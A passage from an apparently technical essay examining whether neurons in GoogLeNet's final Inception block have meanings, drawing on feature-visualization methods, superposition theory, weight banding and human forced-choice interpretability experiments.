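The worst-case theorem shows that a misleading twin exists for almost any function. It does not show that training tends to produce one, and the researchers leave open how often it does. The theorem applies equally to neurons in 3a and 5b, so it cannot explain why the pictures get worse towards the end of the network.

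In a preliminary analysis of 84 GoogLeNet units, Geirhos and colleagues started the optimization from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. Units with a steadier gradient at the very beginning tended to be easier for people to interpret in an earlier study, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. The straightness of the whole path showed no such relation (0.02). If the first result holds up, it would be worth checking whether gradients change direction more sharply in 5b than in earlier blocks.

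### Newer methods for deep networks

If the 2017 recipe is at fault, a better one should produce readable pictures of deep neurons. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried to improve it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* because it fails on large modern networks, however many random disturbances the program applies. They found that the 2017 recipe's pictures for one such network had far more fine detail than photographs do.

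Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. People recognise objects mainly by phase. The new method, MACO for short, therefore sets all magnitudes to their averages over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

image = inverse Fourier transform of r · exp(iφ)

Here r stands for the magnitudes and φ for the phases. Since r is fixed, the optimizer cannot add extra fine grain. The program still disturbs the image before each step, but only with random crops and a little noise.

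Fel and colleagues made pictures for 500 classes in each of three modern networks and showed them to six other classifiers. For a ResNet, the classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of those made by the 2017 method. A test with 174 people also favoured MACO. All these tests used class logits. The article includes pictures of hidden channels but does not score them.

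MACO may not help much with GoogLeNet, which was not among the networks tested. The researchers did not see the excess of fine detail in older networks such as VGG, from the same year as GoogLeNet. They also warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, because a network may rely on features that look unnatural. In one network, removing the crops and the noise raised the logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures less like photographs.

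*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) departed further from the 2017 recipe by giving up maximization. For a hidden neuron, the program selects the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most, each from a different photograph. It records how the activations in several earlier layers are distributed over these patches, then adjusts a new image until its activations are distributed similarly. If the real patches strongly activate an eye detector at only a few positions, an image full of eyes has too many high values, and the program corrects it. This should directly reduce repetition.

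The program also weights each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron. Photographs of birds often contain grass, for example, but grass should contribute little to a neuron for beaks. Without the weighting, the program would copy the grass into the picture.

The tests covered five networks, but again not GoogLeNet. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The first column gives the percentage of class pictures that CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, classified correctly; for real photographs, the figure was 69.1%. The second column gives the probability, across 90 hidden neurons, that an optimized picture activates a neuron more strongly than one of its 50 top photographs does.

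| Method | Class pictures named correctly by CLIP | Chance of beating a top photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 6.7% | 0.31 |
| MACO | 12.9% | 0.26 |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 0.56 |

The low value for the 2017 method in the last column is odd, because Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images usually activate neurons more strongly than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues ran the 2017 method with MACO's crops and noise instead of its original disturbances, which may explain the difference. The table is therefore not quite a fair test of the method used to make the 5b pictures.

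The most relevant result for 5b comes from the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, which also feeds an average pooling step and a final linear layer. For three classes, the researchers made pictures of the three channels most relevant to the class. They interpreted the "zebra" channels as detecting stripes and fur texture, the channels for a dog breed as detecting legs, ears and fur of a particular colour, and the "pineapple" channels as detecting groups of fruit. MACO's pictures of the same channels were harder to read, particularly for the animals. So, at least in ResNet-50, a late neuron can look obscure with one method and fairly clear with another.

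But these nine channels were chosen for their importance to three classes, the researchers supplied the labels, and participants in their user study had little confidence in the pictures of hidden neurons. A VITAL picture is also made to resemble the photographs that activate the neuron most, so it can make their common features easier to see but isn't independent evidence that they have any.

### Merged facets or unrelated ideas?

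A neuron's picture can be a collage if the neuron has unrelated meanings, as neuron 55 of layer 4e does, but also if it has a single meaning with many facets. In the second case, the collage hides that meaning.

The two can be difficult to tell apart in the hidden layers of AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues applied their clustering method to neurons in the two fully connected layers before the logits. For each neuron, they took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. One neuron's picture looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 images that activated this neuron most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so "something underwater" seemed a reasonable description. But the full 1,000 also included bells, human faces and trucks.

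Starting the optimizer from different images did not separate these subjects. For one neuron, it arrived at something like a turtle with goggles whether it started from averaged faces or averaged cars. For another, it produced a yellow dog from starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck. The method that worked so well for class logits thus failed for these hidden neurons, whose place in the network is closer to that of 5b. It would be risky to assume that clustering could separate the subjects in most of the 5b pictures.

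The researchers then traced which parts of the photographs activated the diver-and-turtle neuron. These included turtles, a metal bell, heads and car wheels. In the optimized pictures, the circular "goggles" mattered most. The neuron may combine unrelated ideas, or it may respond to a round shape that all these things share, much as a rim might connect satellite dishes with sombreros in 4e. Nguyen and colleagues thought the neuron could represent either an amalgam of concepts or a less obvious abstract concept. They also suggested that such neurons may belong to a code spread over many neurons.

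For 5b, each possible fault in the method leads to a different prediction. If a collage consists of merged facets, starting from clusters of the neuron's top photographs should give several readable pictures, each similar to its cluster. If the channel objective is responsible, most of the fragments should be of the same kind, and the single-position objective or a bias towards the centre should turn them into fewer, more complete objects. If the image takes an unusual route through the network, it should activate the neuron strongly, but its pattern in the earlier blocks should differ from that of the neuron's top photographs. Matching real activations, as VITAL does, should then help more than changing the objective.

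All three accounts also predict that the neuron's top photographs will have something in common, because a fault in the optimizer can't affect how the neuron responds to real images. If the photographs are as unrelated as the fragments in the collage, the collage may show fairly accurately what activates the neuron. A better method could then separate the fragments, but they would still be unrelated.

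## What is different about the last block of the network?

If the fragments in a 5b picture really are unrelated, and the optimizer has drawn them faithfully, the steps that follow 5b may explain why this happens mainly in the last block. GoogLeNet averages each of 5b's maps and then computes one weighted sum per class. Both steps work equally well whether or not single neurons have a meaning.

### Rotating the neurons

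Let a(p) be the list of 1,024 activations at position *p*, and m the mean of the 49 lists. If W is the table of the last layer's weights, with one row per class, and b is the list of its constants, then

logits = W m + b

Now take any rotation R of the 1,024-dimensional space. Replace each a(p) by R a(p), and replace W by W R⁻¹, which turns the activations back. The mean of the rotated lists is R m, so the new logits are

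W R⁻¹ (R m) + b = W m + b

Every image gets the same logits as before, so the classifier is exactly as accurate, but each neuron is now a mixture of the old ones. If one of the old neurons responded only to pelicans, many of the new neurons carry a little of the pelican signal.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. In the paper's terms, such a representation has no privileged basis. Its axes are no different from any other directions, so there is no reason to expect them to be meaningful.

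The argument partly applies to earlier blocks too. Three of the four branches in the next Inception block begin with a 1×1 convolution, whose weights could undo a rotation just as W does. But the fourth begins with max pooling, which treats each map separately. The maximum of a mixture of two maps is generally not the same mixture of their maxima, so later weights couldn't undo a rotation there. Block 5b is the only one of the nine whose output never goes through max pooling. We therefore have the least reason to expect each neuron to have its own meaning in 5b, though the difference from earlier blocks is one of degree.

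### The ReLU and dropout

The rotation argument covers only what happens after 5b. The block itself would also have to output the rotated activations, and its final ReLU prevents this. Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 0) for one image and (0, 2) for another. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). A ReLU can't output −1.41, so no choice of weights in 5b would produce the rotated activations.

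The ReLU therefore does make the neurons special. Elhage and colleagues list the neurons of convolutional networks among their examples of a privileged basis, which they say gives features an incentive to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. In 5b, part of this incentive comes from the activations never being negative. Two patterns of activation can then be perpendicular only if they have no active neuron in common, so keeping two classes perfectly separate would require different neurons for each. But the last layer doesn't need perfect separation, only patterns that a weighted sum can tell apart.

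Dropout also singles out the neurons, because it removes the average activations of individual neurons. But it discourages having one neuron per class. If a single neuron supplies all the evidence for "pelican", dropout removes that evidence in 40% of training steps. If ten neurons supply a tenth each, dropout removes all of it in only about one step in 10,000.

All ten could in principle respond only to pelicans, but 5b's 1,024 neurons are too few to give each of the 1,000 classes ten of its own, which would take 10,000. If the network spreads the evidence for most classes over many neurons, the classes have to share neurons.

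### Three classes, two neurons

A classifier can classify every input correctly even when its neurons have mixed meanings. For example, suppose the last block has only two neurons, with mean activations *x* and *y*, and there are three classes. The logits are *x* − *y* for class A, *y* − *x* for class B and *x* + *y* − 1 for class C.

| Image of class | x | y | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
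| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In each row the correct class has the highest logit, but neuron 1, whose activation is *x*, responds to both A and C. Say A is "pelican" and C is "chain". An optimizer can increase *x* by adding parts of a pelican or parts of a chain, and both raise the channel objective if they appear in different places. The picture would probably mix the two, which would reflect what the neuron does. The neuron's top photographs might be more misleading than the picture, because pelicans activate it more strongly and could be the only things shown in them.

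Combinations of the two neurons do better. The direction x − y has the value 2 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, so it is positive only for pelicans. The sum x + y is 2 for both A and B but 3 for C, so a threshold between 2 and 3 picks out the chains.

With a third neuron, each class could have its own, but accuracy wouldn't improve because the classifier already makes no mistakes. The example proves that accurate classification doesn't require neurons with a single meaning. It doesn't show whether training leads to such an arrangement in 5b.

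### Superposition

The two neurons in this example have to represent three classes. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Their exact condition is that VᵀV is not invertible, where each column of the matrix V is the direction of one feature. This means that at least one feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, (1.5, 1.5) is 0.75 times (2, 0) plus 0.75 times (0, 2), so the condition holds.

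Storing two features in one number is the simplest way to see how this can work. Let

h = x₁ − x₂

and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then h = 1 and the recovered values are 1 and 0, as they should be. If only the second is present, h = −1 and the recovery is again perfect. If both are present with value 1, h = 0 and both are lost.

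How much the network loses therefore depends on how often the features occur together. If two features are independent and each is present in half of all inputs, both are present in a third of the inputs that contain either. If each is present in 1% of inputs, this share falls to about 0.5%. Features that are usually absent are called sparse, and the sparser they are, the less the network loses by storing them on top of one another.

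Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see when this happens. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(VᵀV x + b)

Networks with two dimensions were trained on five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, a network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

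The researchers explain the difference by two competing terms. For the version without a ReLU, the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σ I(i) · (1 − |V(i)|²)² + Σ I(j) · (V(i) · V(j))²

where V(i) is the direction of feature *i*, I(i) is its importance, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is large if the network leaves out important features. The second measures interference, the false signal that one feature causes in the reconstruction of another. The ReLU sets negative false signals to zero, so they cost nothing when only one feature is present, and that makes room for additional features.

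The networks described so far have no ReLU in the compressed layer, so their neurons are not special. Another version adds one, which makes it more like 5b. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron had a single meaning when each feature was present in at least about half of the inputs. When features were present in only 5% to 8% of inputs, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so these are the best arrangements training found and may not be typical.

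They also point out that the ReLU in the hidden layer was not useful in this version, so they trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, which requires the ReLU. The neurons had single meanings when each feature was present in 30% of inputs. At 10% a few were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. In between, the networks had both kinds of neurons, and those for the most important features tended to keep a single meaning.

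Each ImageNet class is the correct label for about 0.1% of images, which would put 5b at the mixed end of this range. But the comparison is loose, because these networks had 2.5 features per neuron, whereas 5b has slightly more neurons than classes. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### Are 1,024 neurons too few?

If the 1,000 classes were the only features in 5b, the network would not need superposition, because each class could have its own neuron, with 24 left over. At least 24 independent directions in 5b must have no effect on any logit, because the logits are only 1,000 weighted sums of 1,024 numbers.

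In principle, a much smaller block could also distinguish 1,000 classes. Two neurons would be enough if their activations placed the classes at equal distances along a quarter of a circle and each logit measured how far the activations point towards its class. Each class would then have the highest logit at its own point. The margins would be far too small for real photographs, but the example shows that the number of classes alone doesn't determine how many neurons the network needs or how it uses them.

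The block may also represent separate facets of a class. A shopfront and a shelf of fruit can belong to the same class but look so different that one neuron may not be able to detect both from the output of 5a, while the last layer can easily add up the evidence from two separate detectors. Even two facets per class would give 5b 2,000 features to represent, and superposition would become useful. The actual number of features depends on how many facets 5b keeps separate, and the last layer doesn't need facets of the same class to be any more separate than classification requires.

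*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, in toy networks that had to represent 1,000 features, the degree of superposition also depended on weight decay, a training setting that usually pulls weights towards zero. This was true at several network sizes. Two networks with the same number of neurons and the same number of features to represent can therefore differ in how many they store.

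A neuron can also have mixed meanings without any superposition. Removing class B from the two-neuron example leaves two neurons representing two classes. The remaining patterns, (2, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), are not multiples of each other, so VᵀV is invertible, but neuron 1 still responds to both classes.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the difference between the two ideas, gives several reasons why this might happen in practice. One is that a computation may be easier with mixed neurons. To multiply two numbers, for example, a small network can use the identity

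x · y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Some of its neurons then respond to x + y, so they are active when either number is large. A researcher who tested each number separately might conclude that these neurons had two unrelated meanings.

Neurons may also be mixed because training doesn't find the solution with one meaning per neuron. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes small networks trained on tasks that they could solve perfectly that way. With many settings, training got stuck at slightly worse solutions. Much wider networks reached perfect solutions, but their neurons were still mixed. The post also quotes a workshop paper on "incidental polysemanticity", in which a network's random starting weights happen to assign several features to the same neuron and training then strengthens the overlap. According to that paper, regularization and noise in the neurons can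 both contribute.

This seems a plausible account of 5b, where dropout adds noise and no later layer requires the neurons to be separate. But the evidence comes only from toy networks. The post's author acknowledges having no demonstration of mixed neurons without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably explains a substantial share of the mixed neurons researchers have observed.

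If 5b has mixed neurons but no superposition, a suitable change of axes could give every feature its own axis. If it has superposition, 1,024 axes are not enough, and researchers need a larger set of directions, such as the set a sparse autoencoder learns.

### Stripes in the weights

There is direct evidence that average pooling affects what 5b learns. *Weight Banding* visualises the weights that connect each neuron to the previous layer, with the input maps compressed into three groups shown as three colours. In most layers the resulting images vary from neuron to neuron, but in 5b nearly all of them show horizontal stripes. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 and of VGG19, another image classifier, have similar stripes, but AlexNet's does not. AlexNet has no average pooling at the end, and the layer that follows its last convolutional layer can treat each position differently.

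A filter with horizontal stripes has weights that vary from top to bottom but little from left to right. The researchers suggest that the network learns such filters to preserve information about position before pooling removes it. After averaging, the last layer has no direct information about whether a patch of blue was above or below a patch of green. But if one neuron in 5b responds to blue above green and another to green above blue, their averaged outputs still distinguish the two arrangements.

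They tested this idea by changing a simplified network that reliably develops stripes:

- When they rotated all training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the pattern comes from the photographs and not from a programming error.
- When they removed the average pooling, the stripes disappeared. The fully connected layer then had 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training images too closely.
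- When they averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but appeared in the one before it. The researchers found this surprising.

They then retrained GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG19 from scratch with the first two changes. Rotating the images affected all three networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

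The stripes suggest one reason 5b neurons might be hard to name. Some may respond to an arrangement, such as one texture above another, rather than to an object. An arrangement can be a definite meaning, but people have few words for arrangements, and a picture made with the channel objective might not show one clearly. The researchers speculate that the neurons could mainly represent relationships between features if they didn't also have to represent position.

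But the stripes are little help in working out what any particular neuron detects, because compressing the 832 input maps to three colours hides which of them matter to it. The stripes also can't account for the whole block. Only filters larger than 1×1 can have them, and in 5b these filters belong to the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, which produce 512 of the 1,024 neurons. The 2017 comment on 5b doesn't exclude the other half. ResNet-50 also has stripes, yet Görgün and colleagues made fairly clear pictures of a few of its late neurons.

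### Class logits are deeper still

If depth were the main problem, pictures of the class logits should be even worse than those of 5b, because the logits come one layer later. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) explains how depth might cause trouble. Many of its pictures of neurons in VGG-S, a network with five convolutional layers, were easy to recognise. The same method gave much stranger pictures for 4c of GoogLeNet, often with a plausible centre surrounded by random details. The paper suggests that each layer discards details such as pose and lighting, which an optimizer working backwards has to fill in. The details filled in for different layers may not fit together, so errors would accumulate with depth.

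The 2017 pictures already count against a simple version of this idea, since a better method made 4c the layer that *Feature Visualization* recommends exploring first. Class pictures are stronger evidence. Google Research's *Inceptionism* reported that optimizing an image for the class "banana" did not work very well alone, but worked once the image had to share some statistics with natural photographs. For GoogLeNet, *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) shows pictures of classes such as "tarantula" and "pelican", made using a filter that removes noise but preserves edges. These examples were selected, but *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe* links to an album of all 1,000 classes.

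The last layer's weights for one class form a direction in 5b. Apart from the ReLU and a constant, making a picture of the pelican logit therefore amounts to applying the channel objective to that direction instead of to a single neuron. The gradient passes back through the same layers in both cases. If the pelican picture is readable and most single-neuron pictures are not, depth and average pooling can't be the only causes, because they are the same for both, so the choice of direction must matter.

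Training treats the two kinds of direction very differently. For each training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit *k* is p(k) − y(k), where p(k) is the predicted probability and y(k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Each step therefore pushes the pelican logit up for pictures of pelicans and down for everything else. For an activation of neuron *c* in 5b, leaving dropout aside, the gradient is

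(1/49) · Σ w(k, c) · (p(k) − y(k))

with the sum running over all 1,000 classes. Any class with a sizeable weight on the neuron influences what it learns, and no term reserves the neuron for a single class. A rotation of the logits would ruin the classifier, because each one has to match a particular label.

However, not every class picture is recognisable. In tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers assigned many of the 2017 method's class pictures to the wrong class. Class pictures are also easier for people to recognise because they have captions. Someone who reads "pelican" under an image knows to look for a beak, while someone looking at a picture of a 5b neuron has to guess the subject.

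## Can people tell what a late neuron responds to?

If a 5b neuron has a meaning that its optimized picture does not show, people who study the photographs that excite it most should be able to predict which other photographs will do so. Olah and his colleagues did not test this in 2017. Roland Zimmermann, Wieland Brendel and their co-workers have since tested it, first with people in a laboratory, then with online workers, and finally with a program in place of the participants.

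### The forced-choice task

Judy Borowski, Zimmermann and others introduced the basic task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly excite a neuron, and the other side shows nine that excite it least. Between these two sets of reference images are two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and the participant has to pick the one that excites the neuron more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

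The references are either photographs or optimized pictures made with the 2017 recipe, but the two images in the middle are always photographs. To select them, the researchers ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through GoogLeNet and ranked them by the neuron's mean value before the ReLU. The exciting middle image came from places 91 to 110 and the other from the bottom 20. The researchers wanted to know how well people could do at best, so they used extreme images and told participants after each trial whether they were right.

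In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks were tested on 45 neurons, five from each of the nine blocks. They were right in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with optimized pictures. Without references, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and more often sure of their answer with photographs than with optimized pictures.

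A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise. The experts did not do significantly better than the others. With all 18 references, participants were right in 91% of trials with photographs and 72% of trials with optimized pictures. With only one exciting image as a reference, they were right in 73% and about 65% of trials, respectively.

Optimized images help, but photographs help more. One possible reason is that the optimized images excited the neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimizer as soon as its images excited the neurons as strongly as the photographs did, but those images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

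### Five neurons, then sixteen

The first experiment included five neurons from 5b. The researchers picked four at random, one from each branch (119, 684, 844 and 1007), and chose the fifth, 946, because it looked interpretable to them. Participants did reasonably well in most blocks. Only 3a and 5b seemed slightly harder, and this was true with both kinds of reference.

That is weak evidence of a decline at the end of the network. Five neurons with ten answers each give only 50 answers for each kind of reference. If the true success rate were 80% and all five neurons were equally hard, chance alone could shift the result by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Layer 3a also seemed just as hard, though it detects simple textures. One of its neurons appears to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, a clear property, yet participants made two or three mistakes in ten trials.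 So a slightly low score in 5b need not mean that its neurons lack a meaning.

For neuron 844, only four of the ten participants were right with photographs as references, the lowest number for any neuron in that condition, but nine were right with optimized pictures. The photographs that excite this neuron are diverse, and the researchers cite its optimized pictures as an example of common features that don't seem to match any ordinary human concept. People could apparently use the pictures to recognise a new photograph even though it is hard to say what they recognised. If the photographs revealed a clear meaning and the optimized pictures obscured it, one would expect the opposite result. Some of the gap may be luck, however, because the researchers singled out this neuron as an extreme case among 45.

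The second experiment tested 16 neurons from 5b, including the four chosen at random in the first experiment. It covered only every second block, and participants again did well across them.

The researchers had also hand-picked one neuron in each block that looked easy to interpret. Participants did only slightly better on these nine than on the randomly chosen ones, though with photographs they were already right so often that there was little room for improvement. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and could not explain how. So a neuron that looks obscure to an expert may still be predictable, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2017 impression of 5b.

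### GoogLeNet and eight other networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel moved the task online and compared nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They tested 84 randomly chosen neurons in each network and collected 30 answers per neuron. With photographs as references, participants answered correctly in about 80% of trials for every network. None of the other eight networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder to interpret.

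For most of the networks, the researchers found no substantial correlation between a layer's depth and how well people could interpret its neurons. The two clear exceptions were networks trained on 400 million captioned images, whose later layers were easier to interpret than their early ones.

A correlation over the whole network could easily miss a problem in one block, though. If GoogLeNet's scores rose steadily from 3a to 5a and then fell to their lowest value at 5b, the rank correlation between depth and score would still be +0.4. The sample from 5b is also small. The researchers first drew a block at random and then a neuron within it, so about nine of the 84 neurons sampled from GoogLeNet should come from 5b.

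Testing every neuron in block 5b would be affordable. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 1,024 neurons in 5b would take about 31,000 answers and cost less than $4,000.

They also looked for properties that would predict a neuron's score without testing people. They expected neurons to be easier if their activation peaked sharply at one place in the image, or if they responded to few images. Neither property was reliably related to the score. Scores still varied considerably between neurons in the same network, so even a precise average for 5b could hide some neurons that people predict almost perfectly and others at which they can only guess.

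### Covering part of the photograph

Recognising that a photograph excites a neuron is easier than knowing what in the photograph excites it. In principle, optimized pictures should show the cause more clearly than photographs do, because they contain only what raised the activation.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet neuron and, in each, covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, with a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw both copies and had to choose the one that still excited the neuron more.

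Without references, participants were right in 60% of trials, which is better than chance. With optimized pictures as references, this rose to about 67%. Photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch worked just as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, a rule that needs no references, gave the right answer in 63% of trials. The two first authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

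So the optimized pictures helped people only a little, and no more than photographs did. People who saw optimized pictures also agreed relatively little with one another on individual trials, which suggests the pictures leave a lot open to interpretation.

The test used 18 neurons, one from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each block, so only two came from 5b. Accuracy depended much more on the neuron than on the kind of reference. Participants did clearly worse than chance on only one neuron, which was in an early block. One of the easiest neurons was in a late block and apparently responded to yellow and black together.

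A square patch is a crude way to test a 5b neuron because each position in 5b can draw on the entire image. Several separate parts may contribute to the neuron's activation, and covering one of them may change the activation little. Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants tended to do better when the two copies' activations differed more. Participants could therefore struggle with a neuron that draws on many parts of an image, even if its meaning were clear.

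### A program in place of the participants

Testing whole networks with people is too slow and expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the people in the original forced-choice task with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, trained to match human judgements.

Call the exciting references E⁺ and the others E⁻. For a new photograph q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the references in E. The program first computes how much closer q is to the exciting references:

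Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It does this for the exciting photograph q⁺ and the other photograph q⁻, and turns the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how far p moves from 0.5 for a given difference between Δ(q⁺) and Δ(q⁻). Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the exciting references and 0.3 to the others, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.5. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.3, Δ(q⁻) is −0.2, and the difference is 0.5. If α were 6, p would be σ(3), or about 0.95. The neuron's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

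The researchers fitted only α to human answers, using 5% of the neurons that people had judged. Across all the judged neurons, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Even a perfect program would be expected to reach only about 0.82, because each human score is based on only about 30 answers.

They then used the program to predict scores for untested neurons in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring neurons in each network. For GoogLeNet, these groups had average predicted scores of 0.99 and 0.63. When 236 new participants did the task, their results were close to the predictions. GoogLeNet therefore contains neurons for which people can barely tell the strongest photographs from the weakest. If the 2017 comment on 5b is right, a large share of these neurons should be in that block, which anyone could check with the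 program.

Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, though the averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. With all the networks combined, the score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the layers, rises steadily after that and drops again in the last tenth.

In GoogLeNet, the last tenth is almost exactly 5b, which contains the last six of the network's 57 convolutions, so the drop comes where Olah and his colleagues saw the pictures deteriorate. But the curve combines hundreds of different designs and doesn't show whether GoogLeNet follows it. The drop also follows a long rise, and deeper layers tend to score higher overall. If GoogLeNet does follow the curve, 5b would score somewhat lower than the blocks just before it, which is a much weaker claim than that it is "no longer meaningful".

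Wider layers also tended to score higher. Superposition would explain this, because features don't have to share neurons as much in a layer that has more of them. Since 5b is GoogLeNet's widest block, its width should raise its scores, although Zimmermann and colleagues caution that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

### What a high score can hide

A participant can pass the test by noticing any visible resemblance, whether or not it corresponds to an idea. People in the first study said they relied on colours, edges, repeated patterns and the orientation of lines, as well as on small objects. The program doesn't name anything, but does about as well as people on the same neurons. Participants probably don't rely on colour and texture alone, because two older similarity measures had correlations of about 0.5 and 0.7 with the human scores, lower than DreamSim's.

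Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and scored it after each one. Before training, when its weights were random, the score was already above chance, apparently because many neurons depended on colour. It jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as the network became better at classifying images. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. If so, neurons late in a network could score lower because they are more complex or because they are less meaningful.

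Nor does a high score mean that a neuron has a single meaning. Neuron 55 of 4e responds to cats and to cars. If its references include both and one of the two new photographs shows a car, a participant will pick the car and be right. More generally, suppose that a neuron responds to *k* unrelated things, all equally common among its strongest photographs. Assume that a participant answers correctly whenever at least one of the nine exciting references shows the same thing as the new photograph, and otherwise guesses. The expected score is then

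1 − ½ · (1 − 1/k)⁹

| Unrelated things the neuron responds to | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 99% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 81% |

These figures are too high, because real participants will sometimes overlook the one reference that matters. Even so, a neuron with ten unrelated meanings could score about as well as the average neuron in the 2023 comparison. The same formula applies if the *k* things are facets of one idea, so the test can't show whether a 5b neuron has many facets or many meanings, which is the main question about the collages.

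Some correct answers may depend on information that the rest of the network never receives. The first study ranked photographs by the neuron's value before the ReLU, so it distinguished between negative values that the ReLU then sets to zero. The photographs with the lowest values can have a recognisable theme, and several participants said these images were important to their decisions. Once they had identified the photograph that doesn't excite the neuron, they only had to choose the other one.

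The test's most serious limitation for 5b is that it uses extreme images. In the 2023 study, each neuron's exciting references and exciting new photographs came from its 200 strongest images in ImageNet's training set. That set has up to 1,300 images per class, so all 200 could show the same class. A neuron whose 200 strongest images all showed pelicans would get a perfect score even if it responded slightly less strongly to chains and many other things.

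Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much the results depend on this choice, using ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. They kept the references but took the new photographs from less extreme points in the neuron's range. At the 99th percentile, the exciting photograph still activates the neuron more than 99% of all images do, but accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and came close to chance with optimized pictures. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. A neuron that was easy in the original task was not necessarily easy in the harder versions.

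The researchers considered whether the harder task was unfair because the less extreme photographs might excite a neuron for a different reason than the references do. They thought this unlikely because the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. However, a mixture of subjects can also produce a smooth distribution. If activations for pelicans centre on 2 and those for chains on 1.5, and both vary widely, the two groups merge into one smooth curve. We would expect accuracy for such a neuron to fall sharply just below the highest activations, though such a fall could also mean that the same subject becomes harder to recognise as the activation weakens.

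GoogLeNet was not part of this harder test, but ordinary activations matter in 5b. Because dropout makes the network rely less on a few neurons, much of the evidence for a class may come from neurons that are only moderately active. A person who can recognise the 200 photographs that activate a neuron most strongly may know very little about what it contributes to classifying a typical image.

All the human experiments also assumed that single neurons are the right thing to test. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that it can't be entirely misguided, because people do better than chance, but they accept that this does not rule out a code spread over many neurons. An arbitrary mixture of 5b neurons also has photographs that activate it most and least, and people might do better than chance with those too.

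## Are single neurons more meaningful than arbitrary combinations?

A single neuron is not a special unit of meaning if the photographs that most activate it have no more in common than those that most activate an arbitrary mixture of neurons. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison a year before Szegedy's GoogLeNet paper.

### Random directions in 2013

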